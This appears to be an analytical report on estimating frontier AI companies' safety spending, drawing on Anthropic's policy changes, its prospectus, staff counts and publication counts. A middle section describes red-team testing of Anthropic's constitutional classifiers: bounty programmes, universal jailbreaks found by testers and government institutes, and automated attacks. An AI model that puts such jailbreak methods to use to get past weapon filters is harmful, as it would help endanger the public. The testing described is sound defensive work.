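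The timing gives the critics some support. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, though it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy. Reaching it would have required ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how the company had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so removing the threshold probably saved it little money in the short term.

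ASL-4 security would have been the expensive part. Anthropic had never published the detailed requirements, so outsiders can't estimate what it avoided paying. An internal cost estimate from early 2026 would be much better evidence of Anthropic's motive than the policy's wording, but the changelog doesn't include one.

Amodei's list of times Anthropic gave up revenue for safety shows that the company doesn't always put money first, but a company can make such sacrifices and still weaken a particular commitment. Anthropic did weaken its standard in February 2026, when it turned some unconditional requirements into recommendations. Whether that was justified depends on the collective-action argument, and whether cost was the reason remains unknown.

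### The November 2026 pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic was slowing down. The company moved pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the delay would last at least six weeks and that customers could still use the current models. Amodei wanted the time to improve alignment and the security of the model weights, and said that no specific incident had prompted the decision.

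Press accounts differ on what Anthropic paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), a CNN report, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay to pretraining. The cost depends on which it was, because a pause in releases holds back models the company has already paid to train, while a delay to pretraining postpones a product that doesn't exist yet.

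No figure for the cost is public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Most of the first group came from the teams that train and run its models. Assuming 100 employees at $1 million each per year, the second move alone would shift $100 million a year to risk mitigation. Anthropic would pay the same salaries as before, but it would lose the work these people would otherwise have done on new models.

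Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do much damage, although rumours that spread over the weekend of a breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have affected the price.

No known clause of the policy required the delay, so the decision is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes do more than its written commitments require. In April the company had clarified that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and the same discretion lets it decide when to resume. According to Nolan, it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but she reports no measurable test for that progress.

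Amodei also proposed that AI companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. As in the February rewrite, the company recommended a stricter rule for the whole industry than it was willing to adopt alone.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Lifland is right about the time needed, a six-week delay and 100 extra safety staff would increase spending but still fall far short of what safety requires.

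## A safeguard that became cheaper: Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published running costs and test results for two generations of the same safeguard, about a year apart, so outsiders can compare the saving with any change in protection.

A constitutional classifier is a filter that checks users' requests and a model's answers, and blocks material that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains it on a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The list for chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write many sample requests and answers of both kinds, and the filter learns to tell them apart. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the list and generate new samples.

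The main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, because a novice building a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers at many steps.

### The 2025 version

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested two systems, and the best-known results come from different ones.

Human testers attacked only the prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made Claude answer ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying and submitted 113 reports. None got all ten answers. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to use.

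For the second system, Anthropic used smaller models as filters and greatly expanded the list of allowed content. Sharma and colleagues tested it with computer-generated attacks on chemical-weapons questions. The filters reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to less than 5 percent and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. The share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, but the increase was not statistically significant.

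The 23.7 percent is an estimate based on Anthropic's prices and the average length of real conversations. Users' requests, including attached documents, were about 30 times as long as Claude's answers, so about 97 percent of the cost came from checking requests.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a protected model for a week. According to its website post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. The filters held for five days. By the end, four participants had all eight answers, and one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

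### How staged filtering lowers the cost

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the separate filters for requests and answers with a single filter that reads the answer together with the request. The old filters could miss an answer that looked harmless by itself. The single filter cost 50 percent more to run, but attackers found serious flaws in it about half as often.

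The researchers then put a check that uses little compute in front of the compute-intensive filter. Every conversation goes through the check, and only suspicious ones go on to the filter. The average compute per conversation is therefore the compute used by the check, plus the compute used by the filter multiplied by the share of conversations that reach it.

In the first staged design, the cheap check cost about a third as much as the expensive filter and passed on about 10 percent of traffic to it. The average cost was therefore about 43 percent (0.33 + 0.10) of that of using the expensive filter on everything.

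The final design replaced the lightweight first check with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal numbers that the model already produces as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one openly available model would need about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), against 8 billion for a small separate filter. The probe adds almost no computation and passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic, so the design needs on average about 5.5 percent of the computation required to run the heavier filter on everything. This is about an eighth of what the first staged design needed.

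Staging also helps avoid refusing harmless requests. A false alarm from the cheap check only sends the conversation to the expensive filter, so the company can set the cheap check to flag even slightly suspicious conversations. But a dangerous conversation that the cheap check misses never reaches the expensive filter.

Staging accounts for only part of the saving. A newer model and more efficient software alone cut the cost of the expensive filter to about a third.

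The table shows Cunningham and colleagues' results. A serious flaw is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Running cost (old system = 100) | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, separate filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single filter for request and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
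| First staged design | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final design, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold saving in the paper's summary is for the final design relative to the single filter, the most expensive of the four. Relative to the old system, the saving is about 29-fold.

### The saving on a $100 million bill

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year running its model. Filters that increase this by 23.7 percent cost another $23.7 million. If the final design costs 3.5 percent as much as those filters, the annual filter bill falls to about $830,000. Anyone looking only at the safeguards budget would see a cut of more than 96 percent.

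Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the new overhead at roughly 1 percent, which would be $1 million on the same bill. The two results are close, but Anthropic calculated the 23.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.0, a more expensive model. The same filter adds a smaller percentage to a larger bill. The 3.5 percent avoids this problem because it compares the filters directly, although the "old system" in that comparison was a later version of the 2025 filters.

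These figures cover only running costs, not the work of the paper's 29 authors, the training of the filters or the rewards for attackers. The probe built on Anthropic's interpretability research, so earlier spending on safety research helped produce the later saving.

### Whether protection stayed as strong

Attackers found 73 percent fewer serious flaws per attempt in the final design than in the old system. They found four universal jailbreaks in the old system, after an average of 27 hours' work each, and none in the final design in about 1,700 hours.

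The flaw counts are small, however. If the final design had been as weak as the old system, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 flaws on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. That is better evidence that reading requests and answers together helped, but it is weaker evidence about the cheapest design.

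The test conditions also changed. For both staged designs, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones. Participants so had less reason to report an attack that worked on only six or seven of the eight questions, though such an attack would still be a serious flaw. Anthropic also replaced four of the questions and gave participants practice questions with scoring guides, which probably made the participants more effective. The scoring threshold stayed at half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The filters protected different Claude models, but Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the system's strength depends mainly on the filter.

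Anthropic's reported 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent, needs a similar adjustment because the earlier figure is the uncertain one from the sample of 5,000. In the 2026 paper's comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 percent to 0.050 percent.

No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak in the first staged design, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort. In February 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's filter for GPT-5. These results show that skilled attackers can beat the filters, but not whether the cheaper version is weaker. Testing that would require trying the same attack on both versions.

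Government testers had an advantage over ordinary attackers because Anthropic let them see the filters' scores, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The institute's results may therefore overstate what a typical attacker could do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, not only Claude.

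Automated attacks have since improved. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that its automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, within 48 hours each time. Tests that rely on human attackers probably understate what a well-equipped attacker could now achieve.

The tests also give little information about narrow jailbreaks, which work on only a few questions. A company can pass a test for universal jailbreaks and still have a narrow one serious enough for a government to act. In June 2026 the US government suspended access to two Claude models over a jailbreak that Anthropic called "narrow, non-universal", as Willison (2026) noted on his blog.

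In the largest known failure, which tests of the filters' accuracy could not have detected, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to help train its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) explains that the traffic was exempt because it carried an "internal use" label. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this to save money.

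On the published evidence, the final design probably meets the outcome standard in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires filters "at least as robust as" the first version. But the policy doesn't define how to measure robustness, and it doesn't account for better attacks. A filter could perform as well as the 2025 version on every attack known in 2025 and still stop a smaller share of later attacks. Anthropic acknowledges in its roadmap that it cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

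### Why other safety work may not get cheaper

Staged filtering saves money because a company repeats the same check millions of times and most conversations are obviously harmless. But safety researchers trying to understand a new problem cannot skip 95 percent of the work by sorting out the easy cases. They may find other ways to work more efficiently, including by using AI, but the classifier results are not evidence that they will.

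Security can become more expensive as a company grows. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms because it was building more of its own infrastructure. A cheaper classifier does not protect those buildings or the models stored in them.

Alongside its filters, Anthropic uses later monitoring of conversations, access controls, threat intelligence and rapid response to new jailbreaks, according to its February 2026 risk report. Some of this work requires investigators to look for patterns across many users. Anthropic aims to fully automate investigations by January 2027, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products, so this work may become cheaper too. Judging its quality would require comparing error rates, as with Meta's risk reviews.

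More capable models can also need stricter filters. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, because the company's tests showed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff spent several weeks rewriting the constitution with advice from experts, then retrained the filter. This reduced the number of diverted biology questions by about 85 percent, but Fable 5 still could not help with professional biology research. The compute bill for a filter does not include the experts' time or the loss to users who cannot get an answer.

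Anthropic has not disclosed how it used the money it saved on the classifiers. In the example above, the almost $23 million saved could pay for about 23 safety researchers at $1 million each, or for more compute to train the company's next model. Either use would be consistent with Anthropic's promise about filters.

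## What company accounts and Anthropic's share prospectus reveal

Company accounts usually don't show changes in safety spending, such as what Anthropic did with its savings on classifiers, because they group costs by their role in the business and none of the usual groups is for safety. Accounts are otherwise a good source, since auditors check the yearly figures and investors can sue over false ones.

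### Where safety costs go in the accounts

Technology companies usually report four groups of operating costs. Cost of revenue covers delivering the product, including the computing power used to answer customers' questions. Research and development (R&D) covers new products and improvements. Sales and marketing covers winning customers, and general and administrative costs cover managers, lawyers and accountants. The table shows where a frontier developer's safety spending would normally go.

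| Safety spending | Usual place in the accounts | Other costs in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research and pre-release evaluation | R&D | Training new models |
| Filters and monitoring for paying customers | Cost of revenue | Answering those customers' requests |
| Security | Several groups, depending on which staff and systems it protects | Ordinary IT and buildings |
| Risk officers and internal auditors | General and administrative | Executives, lawyers, accountants |
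| Sales lost by delaying a model | Nowhere | None, because the money never arrived |

Companies have some freedom in how they classify costs. Alphabet, Google's parent, counts its content review staff under cost of revenue, while Meta has counted outside content reviewers under marketing and sales in its annual reports. Comparing the same line in both companies' accounts would therefore reveal little about which spends more on moderation.

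In a company's accounts, cheaper safeguards show up only as higher profit. If a company cuts the yearly cost of its filters from $23.7 million to $830,000, as in the earlier example, its cost of revenue falls by almost $23 million. If it switched the filters off instead, its cost of revenue would fall by $23.7 million, and an investor reading the accounts could not tell which it had done.

US rules don't require companies to report safety spending. A listed company must report its cost of revenue, its selling and administrative costs and its total R&D spending. It must also describe its main risks and explain material changes in its results, meaning those important to a reasonable investor. If safety costs rose enough to reduce profits noticeably, the company might have to mention them, but it would not have to publish a yearly total. For financial years starting in 2027, companies must also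 split their main cost lines into items such as employee pay and depreciation. Investors will then see how much R&D spending goes to pay, but not how much of that pay goes to safety researchers.

A rule on business segments comes closer to requiring companies to disclose safety spending. A company must disclose any significant segment cost that is regularly reported to the executive who allocates resources, usually the chief executive. A safety total that reached the chief executive every quarter could qualify, but a company that never calculates a total would not have to report one.

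The rules require a company to estimate one kind of spending on preventing harm, its capital spending on environmental control facilities, if the amount is material, but they have no equivalent requirement for AI safety.

### Anthropic's figures

A company must file a registration document with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gave outsiders their first detailed look at the company's finances.

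In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). R&D World puts Anthropic's R&D expense for the same period at $9.74 billion. The two expense figures overlap because R&D includes researchers' compute as well as their pay.

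Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense. The quarterly bill quadrupled from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026.

Researchers, customers and Anthropic's own staff draw on what the company calls "a single, fungible pool" of compute. It plans and assesses this compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to passages Gan quotes from the filing. With a shared pool, chips that would sit idle overnight can run experiments. But it also means Anthropic can move chips from alignment research to training its next model without changing total R&D spending. If it moved them to paying customers instead, R&D would fall and cost of revenue would rise, but investors could not tell whether safety research or capability research had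 lost the chips.

Assessing compute as a total also affects what Anthropic must disclose. The rule on segment costs does not require the company to publish a figure for safety compute if its chief executive does not regularly receive one.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

No figure for safety spending or safety staff has emerged from the filing. Gan took most of his numbers for Anthropic from it, but his figure for safety's share of compute came from a separate company publication. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main points from a close reading of the filing, and none is a safety budget. This suggests that Anthropic left the figure out, as the rules allowed.

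Anthropic amended the filing twice before the sale. The 2 November amendment still had no price range or share count, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) reports that the 10 November amendment offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Published accounts of both amendments cover the terms of the sale and mention no safety figure.

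Anthropic told investors in the filing that it had delayed releases and limited the initial availability of some models so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities. Both choices reduce revenue, at least temporarily, but no estimate of the lost sales is known.

Anthropic also wrote that demand for its compute had historically exceeded supply, and that it was "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that the company sells less computing than customers would buy so that it can keep chips for research. Doing so gives up revenue, but mostly for the sake of better models, since research includes far more than safety.

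Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. He also concluded that Anthropic would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model. The delay was short, but it suggests that a prospectus can understate, as well as overstate, what a company is prepared to do for safety.

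Companies are often just as vague about how they will use new money. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May and listed safety and interpretability research first among the expected uses, ahead of more compute and new products, but gave no sum for any of them (Anthropic, 2026). Its public share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and no allocation of that money to safety is known either.

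### How much of the compute could be for safety

Gan calculates from the financial statements that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026) similarly reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of compute spending in that half-year went to serving customers.

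The 73 percent includes safety research, along with capability research, Anthropic's own use of Claude and use by free users. That share of the half-year bill is about $6.5 billion. Safety compute could be 1 percent of the whole bill (about $90 million) or 20 percent ($1.8 billion), since either amount would fit easily within the $6.5 billion.

The growth of the remainder doesn't show whether safety gained or lost. The table gives percentages of total compute spending. The figures for paying customers are Gan's upper limits, and the others are invented.

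| Use of compute | 2025 | First half of 2026, if safety's share halved | First half of 2026, if it doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | 38 | 27 | 27 |
| Capability research | 40 | 54 | 45 |
| Safety research | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Internal use and free users | 16 | 16 | 16 |

An investor would see the same fall in the customers' share in either case. Because the total bill grew, even the halved share could be more money. Six percent of the bill for the second quarter of 2025 is $83 million, while 3 percent of the bill a year later is $167 million.

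Some safety spending is also outside the 73 percent. The compute used to filter a paying customer's request is part of the cost of serving that customer. A company that moved money from research on hypothetical future risks to monitoring current users would appear to spend less on research and more on serving customers, even if its total safety spending had not changed.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 website post, Anthropic proposed that developers report how they allocate compute. The company estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research carried out by AI itself used about 12 percent.

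If R&D used the entire 73 percent, safety's 6 percent of R&D would be about 4.4 percent of all compute, or roughly $390 million of the half-year bill. If R&D used only half of all compute, safety would get 3 percent, or about $270 million. These amounts leave out salaries and probably most of the cost of filtering customers' requests.

The estimate is weak evidence for a whole year because, as Gan notes, it relied on best-effort labels for a single week. A large training run that week would have lowered safety's share, and heavy testing before a launch would have raised it. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for an earlier period, so readers cannot tell whether the share was rising or falling.

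A full disclosure would separate capability research from everything else. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which capability research takes 66 percent of a company's compute. Anthropic's accounts don't include the equivalent figure for Anthropic, so readers can't tell from the 73 percent how the company balances capability against safety.

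### Whether Anthropic could afford its safety work

Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so a shortage of money would not explain a cut in safety spending that year. The estimated $390 million of safety compute was about 0.3 percent of the cash on hand. Chips were scarcer than money, so the main drawback of safety research was probably that it used chips that could have trained models or served customers.

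That could change if sales slow. Forlini reports that Anthropic had committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure. Downing and Mowshowitz put the total at about $800 billion, possibly because their figure includes separate deals such as $125.2 billion in data-centre leases. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time while these commitments remain.

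A company in that position would have to cut costs it could still control, such as salaries. Safety teams would not necessarily suffer more than others. The company could give safety researchers unsold computing power at little expense, because no customer would be waiting for it. But a company short of cash might also try to rent its chips to someone else, and it would be under pressure to release new models sooner.

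### Other developers' accounts

OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, including roughly $19 billion on R&D and nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* attributes these figures to the *Financial Times*, which cited audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron had obtained. The report gives no figure for safety spending, which would be $190 million at 1 percent of R&D and $1.9 billion at 10 percent. It was also not the auditors' job to decide which experiments counted as alignment research, so the accounts don't show whether OpenAI was keeping its 2023 compute pledge.

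OpenAI's reported net loss of $39 billion also overstates how short of money it was. About $30 billion of that was an accounting charge related to its old corporate structure. Without that and other non-cash items, the loss was about $8 billion. This is still large enough to create pressure to cut costs, but there is no evidence that it led to a cut in safety spending.

OpenAI's safety share may also have fallen because customers used more of its compute. Gan cites Epoch AI's estimate that research accounted for about three quarters of the company's compute spending in 2024, compared with about half of its compute in 2025. If safety had received a constant 6 percent of research compute, its share of the total would have fallen from 4.5 to 3 percent.

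xAI's accounts are now part of SpaceX's. In a share prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX told investors that it could use its Colossus data centres both for its own AI products, including training Grok 5, and to serve outside customers. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for some of that capacity until May 2029, with a lower fee at first, and either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. At the full rate, SpaceX would receive $15 billion a year for chips that it could otherwise use itself. The passage does not include the cost of the compute that xAI uses for safety.

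The same prospectus did disclose that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses, partly over Grok. Accounting rules require a company to record such a loss once it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount, but they have no similar requirement for spending on prevention. Investors can therefore learn roughly what a failure might cost SpaceX, but not how much the company spends to prevent one.

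Alphabet and Meta publish audited accounts every year, but AI is only part of their business. Alphabet reported $49.3 billion of R&D for 2024 and Meta $43.9 billion, and neither listed safety separately. Alphabet includes the development of its general AI models in corporate costs, alongside unrelated items. Meta reports its AI work mainly within the segment that contains Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Zuckerberg testified to the Senate that Meta spent $5 billion on safety and security in 2023, but outsiders cannot check that figure against any line in the company's annual report.

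### What investors can sue over

A false statement in a registration document is riskier for a company than the same statement in a blog post. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the document misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, whereas for interviews and blog posts, investors generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to ask for evidence before they approve a claim.

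Anthropic's statement about delayed releases is more credible than most corporate claims about safety. It describes past events, and employees would know if they had not happened. Anthropic also had some reason to leave the statement out, since investors might worry about future delays. But a reputation for safety helps the company sell to cautious businesses, so the statement also partly served its interests.

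Courts give much less weight to general promises, and usually treat phrases such as "committed to safety" as too vague for an investor to rely on. A company can be liable for stating an opinion it did not believe or for hiding facts that undermined the opinion, but this is harder to prove. A company would take very little risk by writing that it devoted substantial resources to safety, whereas a court could check a claim that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety.

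Liability can therefore discourage the most useful kind of disclosure. Anthropic's lawyers might reasonably have objected to including in the prospectus a one-week estimate based on best-effort labels. There is no evidence that they did, but the company had a clear incentive to publish the figure on its website instead. Liability also encourages long lists of risks, because a company is harder to sue over a danger it has warned investors about.

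A statement in a prospectus only has to be true when the registration takes effect. If Anthropic had reported a safety share of 6 percent and cut it to 3 percent the following year, the original figure would still have been accurate. Anthropic would have to disclose the cut in later reports only if it was material to investors or made another statement misleading.

SEC staff review filings and can ask for changes, but the cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the regulator has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Auditors check the financial statements, not whether a model is safe. Outside evaluators can look at more of the technical evidence, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

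Investor lawsuits also compensate shareholders rather than the public, and damages depend on how far the shares have fallen, not on how much harm the public has suffered. If a company claims to test every model thoroughly but secretly cuts the testing and earns higher profits as a result, its shares may rise, and buyers would have no loss to claim. They could sue after an accident made the price fall, but by then the harm that testing might have prevented would already have happened.

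Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' profits against both the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue over this duty if they hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. But directors meet the duty if they make an informed decision, have no conflict of interest, and choose something a person of sound judgement could have approved. A board that had studied a cut in safety spending and recorded its reasons would probably win such a lawsuit.

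The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The report must include factual information measured against standards that the board chooses. The board could make safety spending one of those standards, but the law doesn't require this.

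## Estimates from staff numbers, publications and public documents

Company accounts don't show safety spending, so outsiders have tried to estimate safety effort by counting employees in safety jobs, sorting companies' publications by topic, and grading companies on their public documents. None of these methods measures spending directly, and their results can conflict even for a single company.

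### Counting safety staff

In a March 2026 column for Bloomberg Opinion, Olson wrote that investment in safety jobs looked like "a rounding error" next to the money AI companies put into more powerful models. *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the column published by Mentat, reports that she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. Olson called her count a rough estimate. According to Mentat, she did not disclose how she counted or define a safety role. The summary includes no replies from the companies.

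The 3.4 percent is hard to interpret without a definition. Mentat also cites reports of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If Olson used those numbers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had only about 170 between them. It would be surprising if OpenAI, which had closed three teams concerned with the long-term effects of AI, had more safety staff than those two combined. Perhaps OpenAI's 200 included people who enforce the rules for ChatGPT's users, while the count at the other companies covered mainly researchers.

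The percentage is a share of all employees, including salespeople and lawyers, so safety staff could make up a much larger share of technical employees. Salaries are only part of the cost. At $1 million each, 373 people would cost $373 million a year. If the week that Anthropic measured in July 2026 was typical, its safety research alone used between $270 million and $390 million of compute in half a year. An estimate based on headcount can therefore leave out more than half of what a company spends on safety.

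Counting safety staff by job title can give too low a number. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that Anthropic was recruiting analysts to keep its AI from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This work is risk mitigation, but a count of safety researchers could leave these analysts out. It could also leave out most security staff. In 2024 Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees to protect its models from theft, more than the 3.4 percent that Olson reportedly counted for all safety work.

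Other jobs are hard to classify even with a full description. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design Claude's character and the written specification of how it should behave. At Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, he had led a team that studied the possible impact of very powerful AI. Safety was a large part of his reasons for taking the job, but a well-designed character also makes Claude a better product.

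A headcount can also be too high if it includes a whole department when only some of its members work on safety. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a study of organisations across the field, tried to measure full-time equivalents instead of people, so that two engineers who each spend half the week on safety count as one. Full-time equivalents are a better unit, but outsiders seldom know how employees divide their time.

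In the same analysis, the growth curve flattened in 2025, probably because the data stopped in September and missed organisations founded later in the year. A count of a company's staff could show a similar false slowdown if it relied on online profiles that new employees were slow to update.

Even if Olson's figure were exact, it would cover only one date, so it couldn't show a decline. A later count might show that safety staff made up a smaller share of the workforce even if no one had lost a job. Mentat notes that OpenAI reportedly planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If its safety staff rose from 200 to 300 while its total staff doubled, safety's share would fall by a quarter. X's staff figures are more useful for measuring a decline because the Australian regulator used its legal powers to get numbers from before and after the cuts.

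### Sorting publications by topic

*How much of AI labs' research is safety*, from January 2026, attempts to measure change over time. Its author collected the title and date of every item on OpenAI's and Anthropic's research blogs and in Google DeepMind's index of publications. The author then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Items counted as safety research if their probability of being about safety was at least about half.

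This rounding discards some information. If the model gave a title a 45 percent chance of being about safety, 30 percent for capabilities and 25 percent for other topics, the item would count as non-safety, even though safety was the most likely topic.

The author then fitted a separate trend for each company, made of straight lines that join at set points. The table gives the direction of each trend. The last column gives a rough margin of error for one year's share, at 90 percent confidence, assuming that half of the company's research was about safety and that it published the same number of items each year.

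| Company | Items | Trend in safety's share | Possible chance error in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 posts, 2016–2025 | Rising | 34 percentage points either way |
| Anthropic | 86 posts, 2021–2025 | Clearly falling | 20 points |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers, 2023–2025 | Rising slightly | 9 points |

The fitted trends are less uncertain than the estimate for any single year because they combine several years of data. Still, the 90 percent intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so the study doesn't reliably rank them. Its firmest result was the downward trend at Anthropic, which the author called "very robust". The author concluded that the company's reputation for safety came mostly from its output around 2023.

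The data don't fully support that conclusion. The author acknowledges that Anthropic's product teams may have started publishing more, which would lower the share of posts about safety even if their number grew.

The count also seems to have missed a lot of Anthropic's safety work. A reader pointed out that the company publishes many posts only on a separate alignment site, including "Subliminal Learning" and "Putting up Bumpers", and the author said a revised version would need to add them. If Anthropic moved more of its safety posts to that site over the years, the omission could explain part of the decline. Even if the count had included these two posts, a model that read only titles might have misclassified them, because neither title mentions safety.

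Blog posts and a paper index measure different things. Companies choose blog posts partly for publicity, and OpenAI appears to be more selective than Anthropic. Google DeepMind's index includes much scientific research unrelated to Gemini, which lowers safety's share of the list even if safety's share of the work on Gemini matches its share of rivals' work on their models. The study suggests that the index is still a better guide to how researchers spend their time.

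A bigger problem is that all three companies keep most research on improving their leading models secret, because competitors could use it, but have less reason to hide safety research. If a company completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects in a year, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the capability projects, safety is 10 percent of its projects but 40 percent of its publications. If it does the same research the next year but publishes only 4 capability projects, safety's share of publications rises to 67 percent. OpenAI's rising share could be partly due to increased secrecy about capability research.

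Restrictions on safety papers would have the opposite effect, because stricter approval could reduce the number of papers without any cut in the work behind them. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind had told the study's author that getting resources or permission to publish was harder there, though this is hearsay.

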